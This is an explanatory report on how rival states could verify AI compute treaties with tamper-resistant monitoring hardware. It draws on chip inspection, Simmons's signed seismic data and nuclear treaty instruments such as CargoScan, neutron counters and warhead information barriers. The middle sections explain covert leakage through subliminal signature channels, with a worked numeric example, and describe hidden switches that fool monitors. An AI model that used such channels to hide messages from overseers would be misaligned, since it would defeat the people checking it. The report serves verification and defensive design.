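Shuffling the chips before delivery, so that B can't choose where the bad ones go, doesn't help A much either. If half the batch goes to each state at random, the chance that A gets at least one of the ten bad chips is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%. So A cannot rely on sampling to keep its secrets, and also needs to limit what any single box can access and send.

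### When a good chip gets swapped

Even a perfect inspection can't show what happens to a chip afterwards. Computer scientists call this the "time of check versus time of use" problem, and Huang applies it to hardware. A chip could pass inspection at the laboratory, and a courier could then replace it on the way to the data centre.

Swaps do happen. Becker and colleagues mention VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them meant for equipment such as train brakes and fighter-jet radar. Documents from Edward Snowden, published in 2014, described NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment bound for foreign customers, installing surveillance devices and resealing the parcels. Ordinary packaging gives little protection. According to bunnie studios, most tamper-evident tape is sold by the roll on grey markets, and few customers return a parcel because it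 arrived a day late.

Each chip has its own electrical fingerprint, as does the envelope that German researchers built in 2018. The two states could measure a chip's fingerprint at the factory and again after installation. A match would show that it is the same chip, but not that the chip followed its published design when it left the factory. Brotz's rule about sole control also requires both states to be present for the second measurement.

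### Putting the effort into the chips that matter most

Each method has gaps, so the states will have to combine several. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined threats from design through manufacturing and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend layering defences, with the highest assurance for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. They also propose neutral authorities to do the checks, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets.

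A and B have most reason to question the neutral authority, given that Crypto AG was Swiss. They might prefer to each take a random sample and examine it in their own laboratories, so that neither depends on the other's microscope or on a third party's honesty.

*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a company that builds cryptocurrency trading infrastructure, argues more optimistically that a verifiable supply chain is within reach because researchers have already worked on many of the pieces. That seems plausible for a small chip but much less so for an AI accelerator.

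In the box, the most critical chip is the one that holds the signing key and adds up the computation. It can be small and slow, which makes it far easier to check than the accelerators around it. Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which newer accelerators have since overtaken, serves for comparison:

| | Small checking chip | AI accelerator (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 130 nm to 28 nm | About 4 nm |
| Area | A few mm² | 814 mm² |
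| Who can make it | Foundries in many countries, including the United States and China | Very few companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan |
| Infrared inspection | Can count gates at 130 nm, but only limit their number near 28 nm | Far too coarse to pick out gates |
| Time to image one, at the 2023 study's 28 nm pace | Days | About 3½ years |
| Cost of destroying 150 | A few thousand dollars, at $20 each | $4.5 million, at $30,000 each |

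The 3½-year estimate is for one microscope running day and night. It is probably too low, because smaller features need sharper images. A state could buy more microscopes, but it would also need the chip's complete layout, which Nvidia is unlikely to hand over.

The best manufacturing process for the small chip is a matter of judgement. Huang favours the generation around 22 to 28 nm for its low cost per transistor and speeds of about a billion steps a second, but Dorschel and colleagues found the most look-alike cells in that generation. If 130 nm is fast enough, the two states should probably choose it, because they could then count the gates on every installed chip. Designers of warhead-measuring equipment have used even older technology, including processors from the 1970s.

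Even a trustworthy small chip will sign a wrong total if the accelerators send it false figures. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores one way around this, in which a fast, untrusted chip does the work and produces a mathematical proof that the work is correct, and a slower, trusted chip checks the proof.

This can pay off because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an accelerator claims that *A × B = C*. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a checker can pick a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and test whether

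*A × (B × r) = C × r*

For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes about 10¹² multiplications by the ordinary method, and the test takes about 300 million. A wrong answer passes one test at most half the time, so it passes all 20 of 20 tests less than once in a million. Those 20 tests together still take less than a hundredth of the work of computing the full product. AI chips round their results, so the checker would have to allow for small differences and guard against anyone hiding something in them.

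The test shows that a multiplication is correct, but not that the accelerator did nothing else. A could run undeclared work on the same chips between the multiplications it reports. If B had planted a Trojan in A's accelerators, they could pass every test while leaking A's model.

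## What monitoring equipment have rival states accepted under treaties?

Much of the theory behind treaty equipment comes from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the late 1970s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground test shakes the ground like a small earthquake, but the tremor from a weak or muffled test fades with distance. Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) put the necessary spacing between seismic stations at 100 to 1,000 km. Many stations would therefore have to be inside the country being monitored, with no inspectors there to guard them.

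### Readings that the host can read but not forge

Suppose state B buries a monitoring station in state A, and the station sends its readings to B by satellite. If it sends them without authentication, A can carry out a secret test, block the real readings and send B a recording from a quiet day.

Encryption would stop this, since A couldn't produce a convincing message without the key. But A couldn't read the messages either. For all A knew, the station might contain a radio receiver and be sending B whatever it picked up from a nearby army base.

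Simmons's answer was to authenticate the messages without keeping them secret. In the simplest version, the station sends its readings openly, along with a short code computed from the readings and a secret key that B also holds. B repeats the calculation, and the codes won't match if anyone has changed a reading.

Sandia used a code of this kind in its National Seismic Station, adding one to every second of data. The circuits that held the keys were in a borehole beside the seismometers, behind a radiation shield, and any attempt to raise them would destroy the keys. The station held enough keys to change them regularly for several years.

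Without the shared key, A can't check the code, which looks like a string of meaningless digits and might hide a secret message. But if A had the key in advance, it could forge readings. As Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the best B can do is hand over each key just after the message it protects. Until then A has to trust B, and if the message is long the risk may be too great.

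It also leaves disputes that state C can't settle, because, as with the box's reports, anyone who holds the key could have forged a record showing that a test did or didn't happen.

Public-key signatures solve A's problem. The station signs with a secret key, and A has the matching public key from the start. A can check each message before it leaves the country but cannot forge one. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a plan in which the signed readings would go to both countries and perhaps to the United Nations.

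C may still doubt the record, because B built the station and might have kept a copy of the signing key. Simmons dealt with this in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) by linking two or more authentication systems, so that each party needs to trust only the part it supplied. For example, a unit from B could sign each reading and a unit from A could sign the result. A forger would then need both keys, so C could believe the record unless A and B were working together.

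Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensors gave true readings. If a reading is false, the two signatures prove only that nobody changed it afterwards.

Later designs add protections. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes sensors that number every message, so B can tell if A drops one. The "Red Box" in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* signs the data before A reviews it, so A can black out sensitive parts without making B doubt the rest.

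### The message inside the signature

Even when A can read every message and check every signature, B may be able to use the station for spying by sending information through a hidden route, which Simmons called a subliminal channel.

His simplest example hides one bit. The station takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts the result with a secret key. A and B decrypt it with a public key and look for the zeros. A forger who makes up a message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 right. But suppose B has secretly given the station two encryption keys, and messages made with either one decrypt to the same reading. The station uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. A and B both get the reading, but only B learns the hidden bit. The second key also doubles the number of messages that pass the test, so a forger's chance rises to 1 in 32,768.

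Digital signatures can hide far more. In one well-known type, the signer uses a permanent secret key, *u*, and a number, *r*, which should be random and different each time. The signature is two numbers, *x* and *y*. This small example uses remainders after division by 23, as the earlier Dual_EC_DRBG example did. The reading is 12, *u* is 7, and the station's hidden message to B is the number 13.

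1. The station uses 13 as *r* instead of picking a random number.
2. It raises 5 to the power of *r*. 5¹³ leaves a remainder of 21, so *x* is 21.
3. It chooses *y* so that *u* × *x* + *r* × *y* leaves a remainder of 12, the reading, after division by 22. The answer is *y* = 15, because 7 × 21 + 13 × 15 = 342, which is 15 × 22 + 12.
4. It sends the reading, 12, with the signature (21, 15).

A checks the signature with the public key, 17, which is the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23. The signature is valid if 17²¹ × 21¹⁵ and 5¹² leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 18, so A lets the message through.

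B knows that *u* is 7, so the only unknown in the equation from step 3 is *r*:

*7 × 21 + r × 15 leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 22*

Of the numbers below 22, only 13 fits. A has the same equation, but with two unknowns. With numbers this small, A could find *r* by trying powers of 5 until one gave 21, but nobody can do that with the numbers in real signatures. A also can't tell that anything is wrong, since 13 is as likely as any other random choice.

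Simmons found that this channel could carry as much information as the open message. In many modern signatures, *r* is 256 bits long. The rigged box in A's data centre needed half a year to leak a 256-bit encryption key through the spare digits of its reports, but it could leak the key through its signatures in one week.

According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the NSA assumed that Simmons's trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, though prevention takes some care. B can't solve the equation without *u*, so it helps if the box generates its own signing key and never reveals it. But a rigged box could still try different values of *r* until the last few digits of *x* encoded part of a message. To stop that, the two states could use a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, or let A help choose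 the random number. SLH-DSA, the quantum-resistant scheme that would suit a treaty box in other ways, needs the same precaution because the signer can choose a 16- to 32-byte value in every signature.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The test-ban talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted permanent monitoring of each other's weapons plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which was still legal. American inspectors moved in beside the factory gate to make sure that no more SS-20s came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

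The two teams had very different equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Americans measured trucks and railway cars with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes.

American engineers had designed much more than the INF Treaty allowed. Sandia demonstrated a perimeter fence at a full-scale model of a factory gate in New Mexico. A fibre-optic cable inside the fence would raise an alarm if anyone cut it. Sandia also proposed sending data from the site by satellite. Under the treaty, inspectors patrolled the fence on foot, and no data could leave the site electronically.

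The most intrusive machine the Soviets accepted was CargoScan, which X-rayed missiles inside their railway cars. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, then the equipment and the operating procedures, before anyone could use it.

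The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the machine ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The tape presumably worried them because anyone with a stored X-ray of a modern missile could later study more than the missile's length.

On 1 March a missile came out of the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans X-ray it. By agreement, the railway car carrying it waited in a building inside the American compound, under constant watch, while the two governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking it away. The American commander protested, had the car photographed and asked to see inside the missile's canister, as the treaty allowed. The Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day without an X-ray, and the US secretary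 of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister.

Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the machine less useful for the treaty. CargoScan was working by the end of March. Although the Soviets had approved the machine in principle in December 1989, the parties still needed a diplomatic protest and a joint technical visit before they could use it. In the meantime, inspectors could check the missile by opening the canister.

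### Counting neutrons

INF inspectors also had to check SS-25s at their bases, where the sealed canisters might have concealed SS-20s. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the Americans took measurements at one Soviet base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s in the summer of 1989, while Soviet escorts confirmed the results. Those measurements became the standard for later inspections.

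If a canister's reading was within 50% of the standard, the inspectors accepted the missile as legal. Otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for the Soviets to open, regardless of the readings, so a host that had fooled the detector with one missile still risked exposure.

The same kind of detector had a different job under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. There, inspectors used it to confirm that objects such as cruise missiles were not nuclear when the host said they weren't. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out how the two sides checked it. If A is the host and B the inspector, the procedure runs as follows:

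1. B gives A a sample of each item of equipment to buy or examine. Within 30 days, A says whether B may use that model.
2. B brings the working sets to an agreed point of entry into A. A has five days to examine them while B watches. A may partly dismantle them but must not damage them.
3. B tests that the sets still work and locks them in B's own tamper-proof containers, which stay in a secure room in A's territory.
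4. When an inspection team arrives, it checks the containers for tampering and chooses one set. If someone has tampered with all of them, the team can use a spare that it brought along, after A has examined it.
5. At the site, A's escorts take the measurements and B's inspectors watch.

The team tests a detector by holding a small neutron source against it. The result must be within 15% of the sensitivity that the laboratory recorded on the instrument.

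Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) explain in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that a test like this would miss the kind of hidden switch Tolk described, unless the host had to trigger it during the test. This mattered less under START, because B had supplied the detector and only needed to know that A hadn't altered it. A mainly worried that the detector might contain spying equipment, and could take it apart to check.

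The measurement itself is simple arithmetic. Some neutrons are always present, so the escorts first take two background counts at least 10 metres from the object. They average the two and work out a threshold:

*threshold = background + 4 × √background*

If the background is 100 counts, the threshold is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. The inspectors choose up to four points along the missile, and the escorts take two counts at each point and average them. If every average is 140 or less, the inspection of that missile is over.

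Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so a harmless object would exceed the threshold only about once in 30,000 readings. A count above the threshold leads to further inspection before any accusation.

A state could try to cheat by lining the missile's container with material that absorbs neutrons. To check for this, the escorts put a neutron source inside the closed container and take a reading from outside. They then repeat the measurement at the same distance in the open air. A large difference between the two readings shows that the container is blocking neutrons.

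The United States and Russia kept using radiation detectors in treaty inspections for about 30 years. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (Sandia Lab News, 2018) reports that Sandia designed the first ones in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty, and that the parties later approved them for START and New START. American inspectors had recently begun using replacements in Russia at the time of the article.

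### Equipment that many states share

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. It limited the cameras' resolution to about 30 cm, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. The treaty also required that every member be able to buy the same types of sensor.

Before a state could use an aircraft, experts from the other members could examine it and its sensors. They also watched it photograph striped targets on the ground, which showed how sharp the pictures were. The results set the lowest height at which the aircraft could use each camera. Officers from the state being overflown joined every flight, and that state could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Both states received the pictures, and other members could buy copies.

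This joint approval became harder when Russia replaced film cameras with digital ones. What a film camera can record depends on its lens and film, but with a digital camera the experts also have to understand its software. In September 2018 the United States refused to approve a new Russian aircraft that carried digital cameras, then reversed its decision later that month.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 finally used Simmons's signed data. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* reports that the network has 321 stations worldwide. They detect ground shaking, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles or gases.

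Shared keys would not have worked for the test ban treaty, which more than 170 states have joined, because any state that could check a reading could also have forged one. In 1996 *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* therefore recommended public-key methods. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos wanted signatures on the commands sent to stations as well as on their data, because an attacker who couldn't forge a reading might instead order a station to stop recording. Radioactivity detectors report by email, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a way to sign those messages with an existing open standard.

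The host country usually runs the stations on its own territory, so a signature on the data can't rule out interference with the sensor itself. The network partly makes up for this because stations in several countries will usually record the same explosion, and their records would contradict data faked at one station to hide it.

### Why the states said yes

The host gave up very little information in most of these cases. The Soviets had to reveal the size of a missile stage, and a START host had to show that a non-nuclear object was not nuclear. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that neither START nor New START included measurements of warheads, which have proved much harder to agree on. The INF neutron counts came closest to such measurements, but they only had to distinguish one warhead from three. A box that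 adds up the computation used in AI training has to work much closer to A's secrets.

The instruments were also simple enough for both sides to understand. With five days and a set of tools, A could learn a lot about a neutron counter, but it would learn very little about a modern chip. The START procedure could still work for the box if A received sample units long before installation and could destroy some of them. B could then choose at random among approved boxes that had stayed under both states' seals. Only B sealed the containers under START, but A would need a seal too because its box would hold secrets.

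People from both sides usually stood beside the instrument while it worked, and the measurement took minutes or hours. The box would run unattended for months and send reports out of the building, which makes it more like Simmons's seismic station than a START detector. It would therefore need his cryptography and protection against the subliminal channel he described.

The treaties also specified what inspectors could do when an instrument failed or gave a suspicious result. At Votkinsk, they could look inside the canister. B can't ask to look at A's model, because that would reveal the secret the box was meant to protect. A and B would need to agree on a different second check before the box broke down.

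No treaty relied on only one instrument. Under the INF Treaty, START and New START, each state also reported the numbers and locations of its missiles, and the other checked the reports with satellites and inspections. Baker adds that the two countries tracked each other's missile tests by radar. He found no known major failures in these systems or in the test-ban network, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. That is encouraging, but any cheating that went undetected would be missing from the record. Satellites and other intelligence also contributed to these results, so they are weaker evidence of how well the instruments would have worked alone.

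### Where the treaties stand in 2026

Most of these arrangements have ended or lost their most important members:

| Treaty | Equipment | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | X-ray machine, neutron detectors | Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START (1991) | Neutron detectors | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Aircraft cameras and other sensors | Still in force, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
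| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | Monitoring stations with signed data | Not in force, though most of the stations are operating |
| New START (2010) | Neutron detectors | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The test-ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the treaty's stations are the only equipment in the table that still monitors both countries.

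New START inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that its inspectors could not get to American sites while the United States demanded access to Russian ones, according to the former weapons inspector Ritter (2022). The dispute was about access, not the detectors. A box that stayed in A's data centre could keep sending reports during such a dispute, but B's inspectors would still need to enter the country to check its seals.

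## Why has it been so hard to build a warhead-measuring device that both sides accept?

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, but either side could take a warhead off its missile and store it. To check that a state was scrapping stored warheads, inspectors would need a measurement showing that a sealed container held a real one. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) points out that no treaty has ever allowed that measurement. Under the INF Treaty and New START, inspectors used neutron detectors for easier checks, such as whether an object was non-nuclear.

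### The evidence is also the secret

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and each isotope, or variety of the element, has its own set of energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy and produces a graph called a spectrum, which depends on which isotopes an object contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. So a spectrum is good evidence that an object is a warhead, but a weapons expert could also use it to work out parts of the design.

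The host therefore won't show this data to a rival, and may not be allowed to show it to anyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others get nuclear weapons, which rules out giving such data to international inspectors.

An information barrier is meant to keep the spectrum inside sealed equipment and show state B's inspector only a green light for "yes" or a red one for "no".

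The machine can reach its answer in two ways. The first, an attribute check, tests a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. The thresholds can be public, but a plain lump of the right plutonium would also pass, so state A could hand over spare plutonium and keep its warhead.

A template check compares the spectrum with one recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It is harder to fool than an attribute check. It also works with simpler detectors and takes minutes, where an attribute check can take hours, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). But B first has to be sure that the reference warhead is genuine, and then somebody has to store the recording, which is as secret as the warhead.

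### The Trilateral Initiative and the green light

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. According to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, the three parties decided to accept plutonium in secret shapes without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. Proving that would have raised far greater security concerns and required templates the agency could trust.

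They settled on three questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240? Is there more than an agreed amount of it?

The parties found it harder to agree on who should supply the machine. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods, as *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains. The host might then reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If the host accepted it, the agency would have to make sure nobody had altered it. The working group concluded that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together.

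American laboratories had meanwhile built a machine that checked six attributes. Four computers collected the detector data, and a fifth combined it. In 2000 the Americans used the machine at Los Alamos to measure a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with all the data on display. Then they measured the component in secure mode, which showed the Russians only the lamps. Finally they let the Russians choose one of the samples and measured it again in secure mode. One aim was to convince the visitors that an inspector could fully authenticate such a system.

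In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, the physicist Alexander Glaser recalls a Russian inspector saying that a test of one such device proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. Glaser places this in the early 2000s without naming the event, but it was probably the Los Alamos demonstration. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues know of only one occasion when the United States cleared an information barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present. The visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

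The Russian objection was sound. The samples showed that the machine could measure plutonium correctly, but not that it did so with the component inside. A hidden switch could have turned the lamps green for that one measurement.

### The same test with the roles reversed

After the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, the United States paid a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov to build the AVNG, a machine that the three parties had begun designing together. In June 2009, Russia was the host and the Americans had to be convinced.

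*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the three-day demonstration. The Americans sat in a conference room outside the secure area, with a telephone line to the operators, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was not an old recording, they phoned during the measurements and asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video.

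The machine gave the right answers for every test object:

| Object | Plutonium? | Weapons-grade? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of weapons-grade plutonium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of weapons-grade plutonium | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg of lower-grade plutonium | Yes | No | No |

It also recognised an imitation made of californium and europium as containing no plutonium.

The AVNG guarded against the hidden switch better than the American machine did. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that one computer took the measurements and another controlled the display. Grooves in a container signalled to the control computer that the contents were unclassified, so it could show the full data. Data passed only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer could not detect whether an object was a test object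 or a secret one, and therefore could not falsify the results for just one of them.

That argument works only if the machine matched its drawings, and the Americans were judging this from another room. Thron and colleagues accept that such precautions add confidence but generally won't give certainty. The operators also never measured a real weapon component. Instead, they filled in the groove on a test container so that the machine would treat it as secret.

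### Designing it together

The AVNG showed that rival weapons laboratories can design a measuring device together. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, reports that the experts at first met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and emailed each other freely. Luke thinks the narrowness of the problem helped. Both sides had already agreed on the three attributes and on the need to hide the data, so Russia never had to discuss with the Americans which details were sensitive.

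But the work took too long. The parties had provisional specifications by 2001, but the Russians didn't complete the machine until 2009. Many of the experts left during those years, and Luke also blames budgets and policymakers. A similar delay would be worse for AI, since a device designed around one generation of chips might have to check a much later one.

The Russian and American laboratories also had different design habits. Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG* that the Russian machine relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American ones had. That matters to an inspector because software is easier to change than wiring.

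Even if both sides design the device together, they must still decide who makes it. Luke assumes that the host will supply it, because a nuclear weapons site has its own safety and security rules. The host could then build something different from the agreed design. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues warn in a paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) that the host could also keep studying the design in secret for weaknesses after the joint work ended.

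### Letting the inspector choose

Random selection, which MacArthur and colleagues recommend, makes it risky for the host to build something different. Suppose A supplies ten boxes, and B picks one to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If A has rigged one box, there is a one-in-ten chance that B will use it for the measurement; otherwise B takes it home. If A has rigged more than one, B is certain to take at least one home.

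As with sampling chips, this works only if B can recognise a rigged box when it opens one. B also usually can't examine the tenth box, the one that did the measurement, because it has held secret data and A won't give it back.

Britain and Norway tested these arrangements in the UK-Norway Initiative, a joint programme that began in 2007. It was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one to develop an information barrier together. The two countries also held mock inspections, taking turns as the nuclear-armed host. In the 2010 exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to the UK government (2012).

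Britain could not show Norway anything that revealed a weapon design. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that the team used radioactive cobalt as a stand-in so that both countries could discuss every technical problem freely. A later version of the device measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that students from six countries, including Russia and the United States, had taken part in inspection exercises.

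The project shows that two countries with different secrets can cooperate on the engineering. It is weaker evidence about trust between rivals, because Britain and Norway are allies. Glaser also thinks the device became too complicated. He told Princeton Engineering that designers add one feature after another until nobody fully understands the result.

If the inspector supplies the equipment, the host may alter it during certification. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests a check for this. Before handing over a detector, the inspector runs it with a secret list of random settings and records the results. After the host returns it, the inspector runs the same list again and looks for differences larger than chance would explain.

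In one simulated attack, A's altered software counted a tenth of the gamma rays twice, but only during the hour set for the inspection. A weapon with a tenth of its nuclear material missing would then look complete. B's random settings included the time on the detector's clock, so some of B's tests would fall within that hour and reveal the change. The method detected both kinds of tampering that Vavrek and colleagues tried, but it could still miss tampering triggered by something B had not thought to vary.

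### Dividing the machine between the two sides

Specialists from another Russian weapons laboratory and Sandia compare checking software with checking chips in *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007). They observe that software breaks down into individual commands, so a reviewer with full documentation can find any hidden switch in it. A chip's documentation doesn't show what is actually in the silicon, so a reviewer can't rely on it to find a hidden switch there.

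They divide a hidden switch into two parts: the circuit or code that changes the result, and the signal that turns it on. A heavily shielded case can block many such signals even if nobody finds the circuit. They also recommend buying parts on the open market from different makers, and using circuit boards with only two layers so inspectors can see all the wiring.

Sandia later tried splitting the machine between the parties. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), Brotz, Polack and colleagues propose that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply the firmware that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit to receive and display the answer.

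The host's hardware limits what the inspector's firmware can send out. The inspector knows what the firmware should calculate, and the host can't simply replace it with a program that always reports a pass. But the host might still build hardware that ignores the detector and gives the firmware a recording of a genuine warhead. The firmware would then run correctly and turn the lamp green. Brotz and colleagues say that trust in the measurement system remains a major challenge.

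Polack and colleagues would divide the machine further, into six types of module: power supply, detector, signal electronics, a unit that sorts the counts into energy ranges, processor and display. Data would flow in one direction only, so a rigged processor couldn't send instructions back to the detector. The sorting unit would use few energy ranges, leaving the processor with little secret information to leak. The two states could also take turns supplying modules along the chain, so that B controlled what went into and came out of each of A's.

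Each module would be simple enough to test separately. But A's detector might still hide a signal in its data for A's processor to pick up, and B's sorting unit could pass it along without B noticing. Using fewer energy ranges makes this harder. In 2020, Polack and colleagues had only an outline of the design, and they expected the processor to be the most complex part they would have to prototype.

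The states can't just buy a detector. Simple commercial equipment might have been acceptable twenty years earlier, but many newer detectors have wireless links and smartphone interfaces, which a host would not want near a warhead.

### Open hardware

Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, a Princeton group, built an open alternative for about $700. Their information barrier, described in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, compared objects with a template. They used a cobalt source in place of a warhead and made the fake by adding a weak caesium source, which raised the total count by about 7%. The device reliably distinguished the two in 50 one-minute measurements of each.

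The group published its own software and circuit designs, but the small computer at the centre of the machine was only partly open, although its makers had advertised "open instruments for everyone". The computer also ran Linux, which has millions of lines of code, on a modern processor. An inspector could therefore read everything the group had written and still not know what the processor was doing.

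### A home computer from the early 1980s

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further in 2019 by building an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer with a 6502 processor. The 6502 dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting the 6502. A processor that takes a million steps a second has little capacity to spare for hidden functions. And its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead detector specified 40 years later. Hobbyists have also photographed the chip and mapped its complete circuit, and one project built a large working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other processor is better understood at the circuit level.

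They designed two cards to plug into the Apple. One supplied high voltage to a standard gamma-ray detector. The other measured the height of each electrical pulse from the detector, which shows the energy of the ray, and converted it to a number from 0 to 255. The computer did the rest:

1. It counted 262,144 rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection.
2. It corrected the energy scale. Welding rods containing thorium surrounded the detector and gave off rays of a known energy, so the computer could find that peak and adjust the scale to match.
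3. It combined the 256 energy levels into 12 broad ranges, or bins.
4. It compared the count in each bin, *M*, with the count in the template, *T*, and added up the differences using the formula

*χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T*

If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the new measurement has 10,100, that bin adds 100² / 10,000 = 1 to the total. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. A count of 10,700 would add 49. The object passes if the total for all 12 bins is below an agreed limit.

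The whole program was about 4,000 bytes, less than two pages of plain text. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern commercial detector. Kütt and Glaser again used cobalt for the genuine object and added weak caesium for the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the totals fell into two clearly separate groups.

The experiment showed that a very old computer is powerful enough for a template check, but not that it could withstand a state trying to cheat. Kütt and Glaser used laboratory sources, not warheads, and the new cards contained a ready-made power supply and converter chip that an inspector would also have to trust. They say separate parts could replace the power supply.

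B would also need to know that the processor really was an old 6502, because manufacturers still make the 6502 and A could put a modern chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into comparing the chip with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, or finding a way to confirm its age. A would need a field version to be shielded, since Kryukov and colleagues warn that electronics can leak data through radio emissions and power cables.

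Glaser says it would be practically impossible to build a backdoor into chips this simple. That may be true of the 6502, but a country could still cheat through the cards, the memory or the detector. The approach would also have limited use in AI monitoring. A 6502 could keep a weekly total for the box in A's data centre, but it couldn't examine traffic on a network cable carrying hundreds of billions of bits a second.

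### Templates on punched cards

The Apple still needed somewhere to keep the secret template. If A stored it in an electronic memory, B would have to trust that A had not changed it between inspections. Glaser and colleagues proposed using a punched card instead:

1. A privately measures a warhead and punches the 12 bin counts into a card.
2. At a joint session, the machine reads the card and displays its hash, which B writes down.
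3. B selects a reference warhead, perhaps straight from a missile. If the machine finds that it matches the card, both sides accept the card.
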